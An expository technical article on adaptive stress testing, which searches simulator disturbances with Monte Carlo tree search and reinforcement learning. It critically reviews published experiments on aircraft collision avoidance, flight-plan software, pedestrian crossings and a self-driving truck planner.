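If a simulator hides its state but accepts disturbances directly, the tester does not need seeds. The list of past disturbances determines the state just as well as a list of seeds does. Replay works in the same way, and the search can adjust each disturbance.

Lee and colleagues could probably have done this for ACAS X. The compiled program hid its memory, but the only randomness in their experiments was in the pilots' commands, which came from a statistical model in a separate part of the simulator. By using seeds, they avoided handling the commands one by one.

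The crossing study by Koren and colleagues compares the two approaches but also changes the search algorithm. Their tree search chose seeds, while a neural network that took the positions and speeds as input chose the disturbances. The rewards below are penalties for unlikely disturbances, so values closer to zero are better.

| Crossing scenario | Tree search with seeds | Same path, sensor errors not counted | Neural network |
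|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Sensor errors account for most of the gap in the first two scenarios. In the scenario with two pedestrians, about half of the gap remains without the sensor errors, which fits the explanation that the shared seed couples the pedestrians' movements. However, the middle column is only a recalculated score, and Koren and colleagues do not report whether the car would still have hit the pedestrian without the errors.

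They also report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search. To get this figure, they multiplied the average number of steps the tree search needed to find a collision by 100, an unusual adjustment meant to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. Without this factor, the tree search needed about 4.9 million steps in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. The network needed 800,000, 800,000 and 1 million. The tree search therefore used about 6 times as many steps as the network in the first scenario and 16 times as many in the third, but the network used 43 times as many in the second. Even with the factor of 100, the network used 43% as many steps as the tree search in the second scenario, so the claim of less than 1% does not hold there.

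### Networks with a memory

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* removes the need to give the network the simulator's state by using a *recurrent neural network*, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step. The network uses this memory and the previous disturbance, its only input, to set the centre of the bell curve for the next disturbance. It needs that input because the draws differ from run to run, and the best next disturbance depends on what has already happened.

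The network's memory serves the same purpose as the list of seeds, in compressed form. The approach also needs deterministic transitions, because otherwise the same history could lead to different states. It learns from complete runs that all begin with Initialize, so it doesn't need to return to the middle of a run.

Koren and Kochenderfer tested the idea at the crossing with runs of up to 50 steps. They varied five starting quantities: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the car's position and the speeds of both. They divided each range in half, which gave 32 combinations, and started the searches from the centre of each.

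| Search | Sees the state | Starts with a collision found | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | no | 21 of 32 | −146 |
| Network without memory | yes | 29 of 32 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, trained separately for each start | no | 30 of 32 | −126 |
| Recurrent network, trained once for all starts | no | 25 of 32 | −99 |

Hiding the state did little harm here. The recurrent network found one more collision than the network given the state, and its best collision was more likely. But its average reward over the collisions it found was slightly worse (−236 compared with −230). In the earlier crossing study, the visible state included only relative positions and speeds, not the memory of the filter that smooths the sensor readings. If the later study used the same input, its recurrent network may have had better information than the network given the state, because a complete history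 also determines the filter's memory.

The network in the last row also receives the starting conditions as input, so one network can learn from all of them. When Koren and Kochenderfer let it choose starting points anywhere within the 32 regions, it found a collision in every region, and its best reward rose to −92.

A recurrent network can replace seeds only if the simulator accepts disturbances directly. The network learns by shifting its bell curve towards disturbances that worked well, which is useful only if nearby values have similar effects. Nearby seeds generally produce unrelated disturbances, so if the simulator accepts only a seed, the search has to draw seeds at random and keep the ones that help.

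## How does Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening search the disturbances?

Monte Carlo tree search draws seeds at random, records how well each one does, and devotes more runs to the better ones. When Lee and colleagues chose it for adaptive stress testing in 2015, it was best known for its use in programs that play the board game Go.

The search stores its results in a tree. The root is the start of a run, each branch is a seed, and each node is the state that the seeds leading to it produce. If the simulator accepts disturbances directly, the branches can be disturbances instead. For each branch, the program records how many runs have passed through it and the average reward those runs collected from that point on. A run has four stages:

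1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program follows branches that are already in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* At some node it tries a new seed. This leads to a state that is not yet in the tree, and the program adds a node for it.
3. *Rollout.* The program finishes the run with randomly drawn seeds.
4. *Value update.* The program adds up the rewards and corrects the counts and averages on the branches the run passed through.

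### How the program picks a seed

During selection, the program takes the seed x with the highest value of

$$Q(s, x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s, x)}}.$$

Here Q(s, x) is the average return from seed x at node s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, x) is the number of times the program has tried x there. The tester sets the *exploration constant* c.

The formula comes from the *multi-armed bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one that paid little in its first few plays. The first term of the formula is higher for seeds with good results, and the second adds an *exploration bonus* for seeds with few tries, whose averages are still unreliable.

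Suppose a node has had 100 visits and c is 10. A seed with 50 tries has a bonus of 3.0, and a seed with 5 tries has a bonus of 9.6. The program picks the second seed unless its average is more than about 6.6 points lower than the first's. Because log N(s) keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected seed slowly rises until the program tries it again.

### Too many seeds

An untried seed has an infinite bonus, so the program tries every seed once before it repeats any. That works in Go, where a player never has more than 361 places to put a stone, but a 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values. The program would start each of 2,000 runs with a different seed, which amounts to direct Monte Carlo simulation.

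A better formula can't solve this in general. *X-Armed Bandits* points out that with uncountably many actions and no assumptions about their payoffs, no strategy achieves sublinear *regret* on every problem. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, and it is sublinear if the average loss per try shrinks to zero. The search therefore depends on good seeds being common enough to turn up in random draws.

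*Progressive widening* limits how many seeds a node may have. The program adds a new one only if the number of seeds at the node is below

$$k\,N(s)^{\alpha}.$$

Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85. At the first visit the limit is 0.5 and the node has no seeds, so the program adds one. At the second visit the limit is 0.90, so the program has to reuse that seed. At the third it is 1.27, which allows another. The program adds further seeds at visits 6, 9, 12 and 16. After 2,000 runs the root has about 320 seeds, each visited about six times on average.

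The exponent α sets the balance between trying many seeds and visiting each one often. With α = 0.5, the root would have 23 seeds after 2,000 runs, each visited about 87 times. With α = 1, it would have about 1,000 seeds, each visited about twice. The larger set is more likely to include a rare but useful first disturbance, but two visits are seldom enough to recognise it.

### The 2020 algorithm

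The algorithm of 2020 consists of three functions. In slightly simplified form, they are:

```
search:
    best return = −∞
    repeat for the chosen number of runs:
        Initialize the simulator
        G = simulate(empty list)
        if G > best return:
            save G and the seeds of this run

simulate(s):
    if s is not in the tree:
        add s with N(s) = 0 and no seeds
        return rollout(s)
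    N(s) = N(s) + 1
    if s has fewer than k · N(s)^α seeds:
        draw a new seed and add it to s
    x = seed at s with the highest score
    r = reward from Step(x)
    if the run had already ended:
        return r
    q = r + simulate(s followed by x)
    N(s, x) = N(s, x) + 1
    Q(s, x) = Q(s, x) + (q − Q(s, x)) / N(s, x)
    return q

rollout(s):
    draw a seed x
    r = reward from Step(x)
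    if the run had already ended:
        return r
    return r + rollout(s followed by x)
```

The outer function, *search*, starts each run from the beginning and saves the seeds of the run with the highest return so far. In the experiments that compared ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths for each starting position instead of one.

The function *simulate* handles one time step inside the tree and then calls itself for the next. If it reaches a list of seeds that has no node, it creates the node and hands over to *rollout*. Otherwise it counts the visit, adds a seed if the widening rule allows it, and picks the seed with the highest score. A new seed always wins at once because its bonus is infinite. (At a node's first counted visit the formula gives 0/0, so a working program needs a special rule for untried seeds.)

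The line that updates Q(s, x) keeps a running average. If three runs through a seed have averaged −20 and a fourth returns −12, the average moves by a quarter of the difference, to −18. Each Q starts at zero, but the first result replaces that zero completely.

The function *rollout* draws every seed uniformly and stores nothing in the tree. The function *search* saves a rollout's seeds only if the run has the best return so far.

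### Eight runs with the drone

The example of a drone in gusts is small enough to follow by hand. The drone fails at an offset of 3 m. The return is the log-likelihood minus ten times the miss distance, with no failure bonus. The exploration constant is 10, and k and α have their published values. The gusts are made up for this example, and letters stand for seeds.

| Run | Seeds picked in the tree | Gusts (m) | Largest offset (m) | Return |
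|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 | 0.65 | −26.7 |
| 2 | A (new) | 1.2, −0.4, 0.6 | 1.20 | −21.7 |
| 3 | A, D (new) | 1.2, 0.9, −0.2 | 1.50 | −18.9 |
| 4 | B (new) | −0.5, 0.7, −1.1 | 0.88 | −25.0 |
| 5 | A, D, F (new) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.3 | 2.05 | −14.2 |
| 6 | A, E (new) | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 3.10 (failure) | −6.8 |
| 7 | C (new) | 0.1, 0.4, −0.3 | 0.45 | −28.4 |
| 8 | A, E, H (new) | 1.2, 1.6, 0.4 | 2.20 | −12.8 |

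Run 1 only creates the root, and all three of its gusts come from the rollout. In run 2 the root receives its first seed, A, which produces a gust of 1.2 m. In run 3 the widening rule does not allow a second seed at the root, so the program follows A again and tries a new seed, D, after it. In run 4 the rule allows seed B at the root.

The program first has a choice at the root in run 5. Seed A has an average of −20.3 from two runs and a bonus of 8.3, for a score of −12.0. Seed B has −25.0 from one run and a bonus of 11.8, for a score of −13.2, so the program picks A. With an exploration constant of 100, the bonuses would be 83 and 118, and the program would pick B despite its worse result.

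In run 6, the rollout happens to draw a gust of 2 m, and the drone fails. This raises the average for A to −15.4. Run 7 tries a new seed, C, because the widening rule adds a seed at the root's sixth counted visit, regardless of A's average.

Run 8 returns to the opening that led to the failure, A followed by E, but doesn't repeat the last gust. That gust came from a rollout, so the tree has no record of it. The program draws a new seed, H, gets a gust of 0.4 m, and the drone survives. From this opening, only about one seed in 35 makes the drone fail. If *search* had not saved the seeds of run 6, the program would have lost the only failure it had found. Later runs can improve on that failure only by chance, since they don't start from its last gust and adjust it. A simple change would be to add the rollout of every failing run to the tree, so the search could return to any point along it.

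### How deep the tree gets

Each run adds at most one node, so 2,000 runs of 50 steps each produce at most 2,000 nodes. If the program spread its visits evenly, each of the root's 320 seeds would get about six runs and have two or three seeds below it. The deepest nodes would be four steps from the start. An average run would follow the tree for two or three steps, counting the newly drawn seed, and about 95% of its disturbances would come from the rollout.

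Better seeds get more visits. A drawing in the 2015 article by Lee and colleagues shows a tree after 1,000 runs that is broad overall and much deeper in a few places. The widening rule still limits the depth, because some visits to every node along a path must go to new seeds. The depths below are for the most lopsided case possible, in which all other visits to each node go to a single seed. Lee and colleagues used 50 steps and the same c, k and α in all three experiments.

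| Experiment | Runs per start | Seeds at the root | Greatest possible depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three aircraft | 1,000 | 178 | about 21 steps |
| Two aircraft | 2,000 | 320 | about 24 steps |
| ACAS X compared with TCAS | 3,000 | 452 | about 27 steps |

In a 50-step run with two aircraft, at least the last 26 disturbances therefore come from a rollout. The search can choose early disturbances that make a failure more likely, but it cannot refine those near the end.

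Whether this matters depends on how long the effects of a disturbance last. In the aircraft simulations, a pilot's next command depends on the present one, so an early turn can affect the whole encounter. For the drone, the effect of each gust halves at every step. If its runs lasted 50 steps, the first few gusts would have no noticeable effect on a failure at step 40.

Random endings also lower the likelihood of the paths found. The log-likelihood of a gust drawn from a bell curve is on average 0.5 below that of still air. With one disturbance per step, this lowers the log-likelihood of a 26-step path by 13, which divides its density by about 440,000. The drop would be far larger at the pedestrian crossing, where each step has at least six disturbances. This is a second reason, besides the use of seeds, why the tree search of Koren and colleagues left small sensor errors throughout its paths.

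### Committing to one seed at a time

The 2015 version uses a different procedure to search deeper. After a fixed number of runs, it commits to the seed at the root with the highest average. It then starts a new search from the state this seed leads to, commits to a second seed, and continues until the run ends. Late disturbances therefore get as many runs as early ones, and the rollouts become shorter with every decision. This requires up to 50 searches instead of one.

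The search can't undo a commitment, so if the first seed was a poor choice, all later searches start from the wrong state. In the drone example, the 2015 version would commit to seed A after the eighth run. This fixes the first gust at 1.2 m, even though a failure caused by a single 3 m gust is more likely.

Choosing the seed with the highest average is also a doubtful rule. *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees* (Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues, 2010) returns the most visited action instead and calls this much better than choosing by average. *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, 2013) explains that a high average may rest on a single run. In stress testing, that run may have done well because of its rollout, which the search discards when it commits to the seed.

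The 2015 pseudocode returns only the chosen seed and doesn't save the best path. But the accompanying text says the algorithm returns the path with the highest reward found, so the program may have saved it anyway. The two articles report identical success rates for two and three aircraft and identical example encounters, so their results probably come from the same experiments. It is unclear which version of the algorithm produced them.

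The other difference is a second widening rule, which is present in the 2015 version but switched off. It is meant for problems where the same action can lead to different states. Couëtoux and colleagues use a small game to show why such problems need it. A player starts at position 0 and makes two moves of length 0 to 1, each with a small random error. After each move, the player earns 70 points below position 1, nothing between 1 and 1.7, and 100 beyond 1.7. The best plan is to stop just short of 1 and then jump across the gap, for a total of 170.

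With one widening rule, the search settled on 140 points, and more computing time made the result worse. Because of the random error, a move never leads to exactly the same position twice, so the search never returns to a position to find the best second move from it. It evaluates each first move by what happens when the second is random. From position 0.9, a random second move earns 70 points with probability 0.1, nothing with probability 0.7 and 100 with probability 0.2, an average of 27. From position 0, it earns 70 almost every time, so the search favors staying near the start.

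*Double progressive widening* fixes this by limiting how many next states each action may have, so the program has to revisit them. With this second rule, the search reached 170. A seed always leads to the same next state, so Lee and colleagues set the rule's constants to k′ = 1 and α′ = 0, which allows exactly one next state per seed. The 2020 version drops the rule. A tester would need it if the simulator contained randomness that the seeds don't control.

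### Averages in a problem without chance

The seeds determine a run's outcome, so the value of an opening sequence of seeds should be the best return that any continuation can achieve. The algorithm instead stores the average return over the continuations it has tried, most of which are random.

The game with the gap shows the difference even without the random error. Position 0.9 is worth 100 points to a player who knows the right second move, but its first visits average about 27. The average approaches 100 only after the program has found good second moves and used them many times. That happens soon in a two-move game but mostly doesn't in a 50-step search with six visits per opening. The program therefore favours openings where random continuations do fairly well over openings where one rare continuation does very well.

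Lee and colleagues (2020) address part of the problem by saving the best path separately. They note that this path will probably come from a rollout and that the tree would not otherwise store it. Selection is still based on the averages, however.

The alternative is to store the best return seen from each node. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) does this in a related method that looks for any failure rather than the most likely one, giving each node the best value among its children. This is reasonable when transitions are deterministic, because a replay reproduces the best outcome, but with random transitions it would steer the search toward lucky outcomes that it couldn't repeat. The search also needs a large enough exploration bonus, because a single good run raises the value of every node along its path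 and can keep the search there.

### An exploration constant of 100

The exploration bonus is in the same unit as the return, so a suitable c depends on how much the returns differ. In the aircraft experiments, most of the return is a distance, probably in feet. With c = 100 and 2,000 visits at the root, a seed tried once gets a bonus of 276, and a seed tried 100 times gets 28.

Suppose the first rollout after a seed leaves the aircraft so far apart that the seed scores 300 points below the leading seed's average. The search won't try that seed again in 2,000 runs, even if the rollout was unlucky. If the program measured distance in metres instead of feet, the gap would be 91 points and the search would try the seed again, so the choice of units affects the search.

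For returns between 0 and 1, the standard bandit formula sets c to √2. If the returns in an encounter vary by 1,000 points, the equivalent constant is about 1,400, so setting c to 100 makes the search much greedier than the standard choice. That may suit a budget of 2,000 runs, but Lee and colleagues don't explain how they chose c. Zhang and colleagues avoid the dependence on units by rescaling their values to between 0 and 1 before adding the bonus. They still leave c to the engineer because they doubt that one setting suits every problem.

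The constant also affects how strongly the search favours *likely* failures. The reward ranks failing paths by likelihood alone, but the selection formula uses averages that still include continuations that don't fail, with penalties of hundreds of points. Lee and colleagues' statement that the search spends all its effort on maximising the likelihood once it has found a failure therefore describes the reward but not the selection formula.

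Even when two openings always lead to failure, the search only weakly favours the one with likelier failures. Suppose the failures after one are 20 times as likely as those after the other, a difference of 3 points in log-likelihood. When the likelier opening has had 100 visits, the formula gives the other about 81. The tree mainly steers the search towards failures, and finding a likely failure depends largely on saving the best of many runs.

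### Does the search converge?

Lee and colleagues (2020) state that Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening converges to the optimal solution as the number of runs increases, citing work by Couëtoux and colleagues. That work doesn't contain a proof. The conclusion of the December 2010 version says that a formal proof is still missing and is the main task ahead. The abstract of the revised *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees* (2011) still says only that the paper will "discuss its consistency".

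Auger and colleagues published a proof in 2013 for a modified algorithm. Their setting fits adaptive stress testing quite well. They allow infinitely many actions, require a fixed maximum number of steps, and assume that a random draw has some chance of producing a nearly optimal action. The drone's last gust satisfies this assumption, because any gust slightly larger than necessary is nearly optimal. The proof also requires rewards between 0 and 1. Log-likelihoods have no lower limit, but a tester could cut off very low returns and rescale the rest without changing the best path.

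The algorithm itself is different in two ways. First, its exploration bonus contains a power of N(s) where the usual formula has a logarithm:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N(s)^{e}}{N(s, x)}}$$

The search therefore retries neglected actions much sooner. Auger and colleagues say they don't know whether a similar result holds without this change, and Lee and colleagues used the logarithm.

Secondly, the exponents e and α in the proof depend on the depth of the node. For a problem with 50 steps, the proof requires α = 1/497 ≈ 0.002 at the root, where Lee and colleagues used 0.85. At that value, the root would receive its second seed after 2⁴⁹⁷ visits, a number with 150 digits. The error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/500), where n is the number of runs, so halving it takes 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many runs. Even for the three-step drone problem, halving the bound takes about a billion times as many. Auger and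 colleagues didn't use these exponents in their own experiments either, but chose fixed values by hand.

A much simpler argument applies to the path that the 2020 algorithm returns. Whenever the root receives a new seed, the program draws that seed and all later ones at random, so the run is an ordinary direct Monte Carlo run. The widening rule guarantees that these runs keep occurring, and they make up about 320 of the first 2,000. If paths close to the best return have a positive probability under the disturbance model, one of these runs will eventually produce one, and the program will save it.

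The saved path therefore converges to the highest return. But the argument doesn't depend on the averages or the selection formula, and direct Monte Carlo simulation has the same guarantee, so convergence is no reason to prefer the tree search. Only experiments or a finite-time analysis can establish whether the tree search does better within a realistic number of runs.

The theory is less encouraging for limited numbers of runs. *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) devotes a section to the "poor finite-time performance" of the usual selection formula. One cause is the logarithm. With c = 100, a seed that scores 300 points below the leader on its first try is not tried again until log N(s) exceeds 9, which takes about 8,100 visits. If the second try is equally bad, the third comes only after about 66 million. If the best path begins with a seed whose first rollouts went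 badly, the search may not return to it in any practical time.

Later algorithms choose new actions more deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *POLY-HOOT*, criticise progressive widening because it determines when to try a new action but not which one. They combine tree search with a method that divides the range of actions into smaller and smaller regions and samples more often where returns are high. They also use a power instead of a logarithm in the bonus, and analyse how quickly the estimates improve with a finite number of runs.

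That criticism applies to stress testing only if the simulator accepts disturbances directly. If it takes random seeds instead, neighbouring seeds have unrelated effects, so dividing them into regions would be no better than drawing them at random.

### Searching regions of disturbances

Zhang and colleagues use a tree in which each branch is a region of input values. They divide a run into a few time intervals and keep each input constant within an interval. In one of their examples, a car has a throttle input between 0 and 100 and a brake input between 0 and 325. Cutting each range in half gives four regions, such as high throttle with light braking. A path from the root to the bottom of the tree specifies a region for every interval.

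The tree picks only regions of inputs. When the program adds a node, a *hill-climbing* algorithm, which makes repeated adjustments that improve the result, looks for the best exact inputs within the chosen regions and across the whole range for later intervals. This search replaces the random rollout. Once the tree search has used up its budget, a longer round of hill climbing starts from the most promising sequence of regions.

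Zhang and colleagues designed one test to defeat hill climbing when it is used alone. The target failure occurs when the car reaches a speed of 100 within 29 seconds and then drops to 65 or less during the last second. The score reflects only one of these conditions at a time, so following it doesn't lead the search to accelerate first and brake later. A tree search built to try different regions in different intervals can find the combination.

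For adaptive stress testing, this approach would remove two weaknesses of the seed-based search. Hill climbing could reduce unnecessary disturbances to almost zero, including those near the end of a run, and the tree would need only as many levels as there are intervals. The program would have to score runs by their return instead of by closeness to failure alone.

This method has its own drawbacks. Each new node takes a round of hill climbing, for which Zhang and colleagues allow 5 to 15 seconds, whereas the seed-based search needs one run. Disturbances that follow a bell curve have no natural limits, so the tester must choose where to cut them off. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of disturbances. With six disturbances at the pedestrian crossing, halving each range gives 64 regions per interval, and with twelve it gives 4,096. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer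 a second version that applies progressive widening to the regions too. It first uses hill climbing to look for good inputs anywhere in a part of the range that the tree hasn't covered, then adds the region that contains them.

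## How well has the method worked in experiments?

In experiments on aircraft, flight plans and a self-driving truck, adaptive stress testing found far more failures than direct Monte Carlo simulation. There is much less evidence that it finds the *most likely* failures, and in the truck study another method found failures that were much more likely.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from the statistical model of the national airspace and did one tree search of 2,000 runs from each. Both aircraft carried the ACAS X prototype. The sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots obeyed every advisory after a delay of five seconds, or three for follow-up advisories. The search therefore controlled only the aircraft movements that no advisory specified. It found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions.

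In a second experiment, three aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre, which they would have reached after about 40 seconds. With 1,000 runs per start, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starts.

These percentages are not detection rates. When the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether one was impossible or the search missed it.

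In the comparison with direct Monte Carlo simulation, both methods had the same computing time on a laptop, and the time the tree search spent on its own calculations counted toward its limit. Across 100 starting situations with two aircraft, the tree search found more near collisions as the time limit grew, while direct simulation found none at any limit.

At the official average of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, which is for a later version of the software, 2,000 random runs from each of 100 starts should produce about 35 near collisions. If direct simulation had time for about that many runs, it probably found none because a few very dangerous starts account for most of the average, and this sample of 100 contained none of them. In that case, the tree search found near collisions from starts where random flying almost never leads to one. That is a hard test of whether it can find failures,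 but the failures it found contribute little to the overall risk.

Lee and colleagues themselves describe several of the encounters as operationally very rare. In one, an aircraft turns at about 1.5 times the standard rate while descending fast. In others, a pilot first flies against the advisory, or suddenly accelerates towards the other aircraft just before they pass. The sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than the disturbance model implies, because real pilots receive traffic alerts beforehand, which the simulator leaves out.

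A failure involving three aircraft is better evidence for the method. The collision avoidance systems coordinate in pairs, and in this encounter each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three got the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem when Lee and colleagues reported it, so the search had rediscovered a real design fault without any information about how the software works.

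The experiment doesn't show whether the search found the most likely failure from a given start. Direct simulation produced no failures to compare with, and the likelihood of the best possible path is unknown.

The comparison between ACAS X and TCAS is a different kind of check, because large Monte Carlo studies had already shown that ACAS X is safer. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting points, with 3,000 runs each, for near collisions that happen with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They then swapped the two systems and searched again. Each search returned its ten best paths.

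| System that fails | Paths with a near collision | Starts they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X only | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS only | 39 | 22 |

The number of starts is a better measure than the 39% increase in paths that Lee and colleagues point to, because the ten paths from one start may be variations on each other. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. The result agrees with the earlier studies but is only moderately strong evidence.

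### Flight plans

Moss and colleagues reported more dramatic numbers when they tested the software that predicts an aircraft's path from its flight plan. Each plan led from San Francisco to Los Angeles through up to 12 waypoints. For each waypoint, the simulator drew a direction and distance from the previous one, a wind direction and a wind speed. A failure was a discrepancy of more than 10 feet in the length of a turn.

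They compared the tree search with three alternatives, each with 5,000 runs. The first sampled existing routes from a navigational database, as the developers already did. The second was direct Monte Carlo simulation. The third was the *cross-entropy method*, which draws samples from a trial distribution, keeps the best, fits the distribution to them and repeats. The discrepancies below are derived from the published miss distances.

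| Method | Failures | First failure | Largest discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing routes | 0 | none | about 2 inches |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | run 128 | about 130 nautical miles |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 | about 79 nautical miles |
| Tree search | 4,394 | run 61 | about 159 nautical miles |

The software failed in 88% of the tree search's runs, compared with 0.1% for direct simulation. Most of that difference arises because the search keeps returning to similar plans once it has found one that fails. Moss and colleagues also inserted the best choice found so far halfway through each rollout, which makes this repetition more likely. They acknowledge that some of the failures differ only slightly, and they don't count distinct faults.

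Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. The tree search also found failures that the other methods missed, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. This finding is more useful than the total count, because a check for duplicate waypoints would not catch such failures.

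The difference between a first failure at run 61 and one at run 128 means little, because Moss and colleagues appear to have run each method only once. They also observe that the tree search behaved much like direct simulation until about run 500.

They also report that the tree search's failures are about 13 times as likely as those of direct simulation. The printed formula for this measure is a ratio of two log-likelihoods, which can't be right. The log-likelihoods are negative here, so a ratio above 1 would mean a *less* likely failure. The cross-entropy method's value of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ would give its failures a likelihood close to 1, but the text describes them as extremely unlikely. The values make sense only as ratios of likelihoods, which is how the text interprets them.

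A factor of 13 is then a difference of 2.6 in log-likelihood. A plan with 12 waypoints contains 48 normally distributed numbers, so the log-likelihoods of random plans have a standard deviation of √(48/2) ≈ 4.9. The average over direct simulation's five failures is uncertain by about 4.9/√5 ≈ 2.2, so an advantage of 2.6 could easily be due to chance.

It is also a small part of the possible increase in likelihood. In a typical random plan, each of the 48 numbers lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 on average, compared with a number at its most likely value. If a failure needs only one leg of length zero, the other 47 numbers could all take their most likely values. Such a plan would be more than ten billion times (about e^23.5) as likely as a typical random failure. The reward did little to steer the search toward such a plan, because it also counted severity. Doubling the discrepancy added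 as much reward as making the plan e^69 times as likely.

The cross-entropy method was a fairly weak baseline. Moss and colleagues started it with legs that averaged 1 nautical mile, compared with 50 in the disturbance model. Such short legs make close waypoints common, but they also make the plans very improbable from the start.

The existing routes produced no failures. How much the failures matter in practice therefore depends on how often real flight plans contain waypoints as close together as the simulated ones. Moss and colleagues add that engineers would have to run each failure through the complete flight management system to see its effect on a flight.

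### Why a learned policy can beat the tree

In all three pedestrian-crossing scenarios, Koren and colleagues found better-scoring collisions with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances, than with tree search. The use of seeds explains part of the difference, but the two methods also learn in different ways.

The program draws disturbances from the network's bell curves for a batch of 4,000 time steps, or at least 40 runs. For each draw, it estimates whether the run went better or worse than usual from that situation. It then adjusts the network to make the better draws more probable. The training method, *trust region policy optimization*, limits how far the network's behaviour can change in one update. The first scenario's 800,000 steps amount to 200 updates.

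This procedure can remove a useless disturbance without touching the others. Suppose one sensor error has no effect on the collision, and the network draws it from a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation σ. If an error of x costs x²/2, the average cost is

$$\frac{m^2 + \sigma^2}{2}.$$

Moving m towards zero or shrinking σ always lowers this cost. The study used a different penalty, but it also falls as errors shrink. If each update removed a tenth of the remaining offset, 50 updates would reduce it to about 0.5% of its original size. The tree search, by contrast, can only keep or drop a whole seed.

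A network also applies what it learns in one run to others. If the pedestrian is 1 m from the kerb and the car is 10 m away, the network responds the same way regardless of how they got there. The tree search can't do this because it works only from the seeds. The network can also improve the last steps before a collision as easily as the first steps, whereas the tree search leaves most late disturbances to random rollouts.

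The collision paths reflect these differences. In the first scenario, the tree's pedestrian almost stops and then turns sharply into the car, while the network's pedestrian follows a smoother curve that needs less acceleration. In the scenario with two pedestrians, the one who isn't hit accelerates hard across the road in the tree's path, but turns slightly at the start and then walks steadily in the network's path.

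The study is less informative about how well either method finds rare failures. In the second scenario, the pedestrian starts where ordinary walking should already lead to a collision. The network's path scores −1.7, so it needs almost no disturbance. The tree search found a collision after 18,500 steps on average, or about 185 full-length runs. Direct Monte Carlo simulation might have done well here too, but Koren and colleagues didn't include it. They also give only one score per method and scenario, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

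### A commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Three of the nine authors work at Torc Robotics, which also supported the research. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway.

The disturbance is an error in the position at which the truck perceives the other vehicle. At each time step, the search chooses one error along the road and one across it. Under the disturbance model, both follow bell curves around zero, with standard deviations that grow with the distances x and y to the vehicle:

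$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

If the distances are in metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 m for a vehicle 50 m ahead. The reward is log p for each error, 0 for a collision, and −5,000 − 1,000 × (smallest distance to the vehicle) for a run without a collision. The network learned with *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that rewards varied choices as well as good results.

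Warner and colleagues treat the disturbance model as a requirement for sensors rather than fitting it to a real one, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. They don't account for how long errors last. The model draws a new error at every step, so a bias of one standard deviation in the same direction for 100 steps has a density e⁻⁵⁰ times that of no error. A sensor with a fixed calibration fault would produce this bias at every step, even if each error were within the requirement. If such faults followed a bell curve with the same spread, about one sensor in six would have a bias at least this large in a given direction.

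The study also included *diffusion-based failure sampling*. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training examples. Here the samples are sequences of position errors. The program runs them, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those and repeats.

| Method | Runs | Computing time | Collisions | Average log-likelihood of collisions |
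|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 26 h 14 min | 0 | none |
| Adaptive stress testing, training | 1,000 | 8 h 56 min | 877 | −4,506 |
| Adaptive stress testing, trained | 300 | 5 h 32 min | 284 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling, training | 1,000 | 12 h 57 min | 24 | −1,496 |
| Diffusion sampling, trained | 300 | 3 h 53 min | 9 | −1,491 |

With no collisions in 2,000 random runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the truck's failure probability in this scenario is below about 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused hundreds of collisions in a third of the computing time, which is good evidence that it can break software that random testing can't. Warner and colleagues also ran the same Monte Carlo test on the Intelligent Driver Model, the basis of the driving software in the crossing experiments, and it failed in 40.1% of runs. Success against that model is therefore weak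 evidence of how a search would perform against commercial software.

The last column is much less favourable to adaptive stress testing. After training, its collisions had an average log-likelihood about 1,380 lower than the diffusion model's, a factor of roughly 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability density. Longer runs can't explain the gap, because according to Warner and colleagues the diffusion model's collisions are about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs, which last the full length of the simulation. The agent's errors must have been too large overall, though not necessarily because of a single extreme one. If a run had 700 steps, the gap would average about 2 points of log-likelihood per step.

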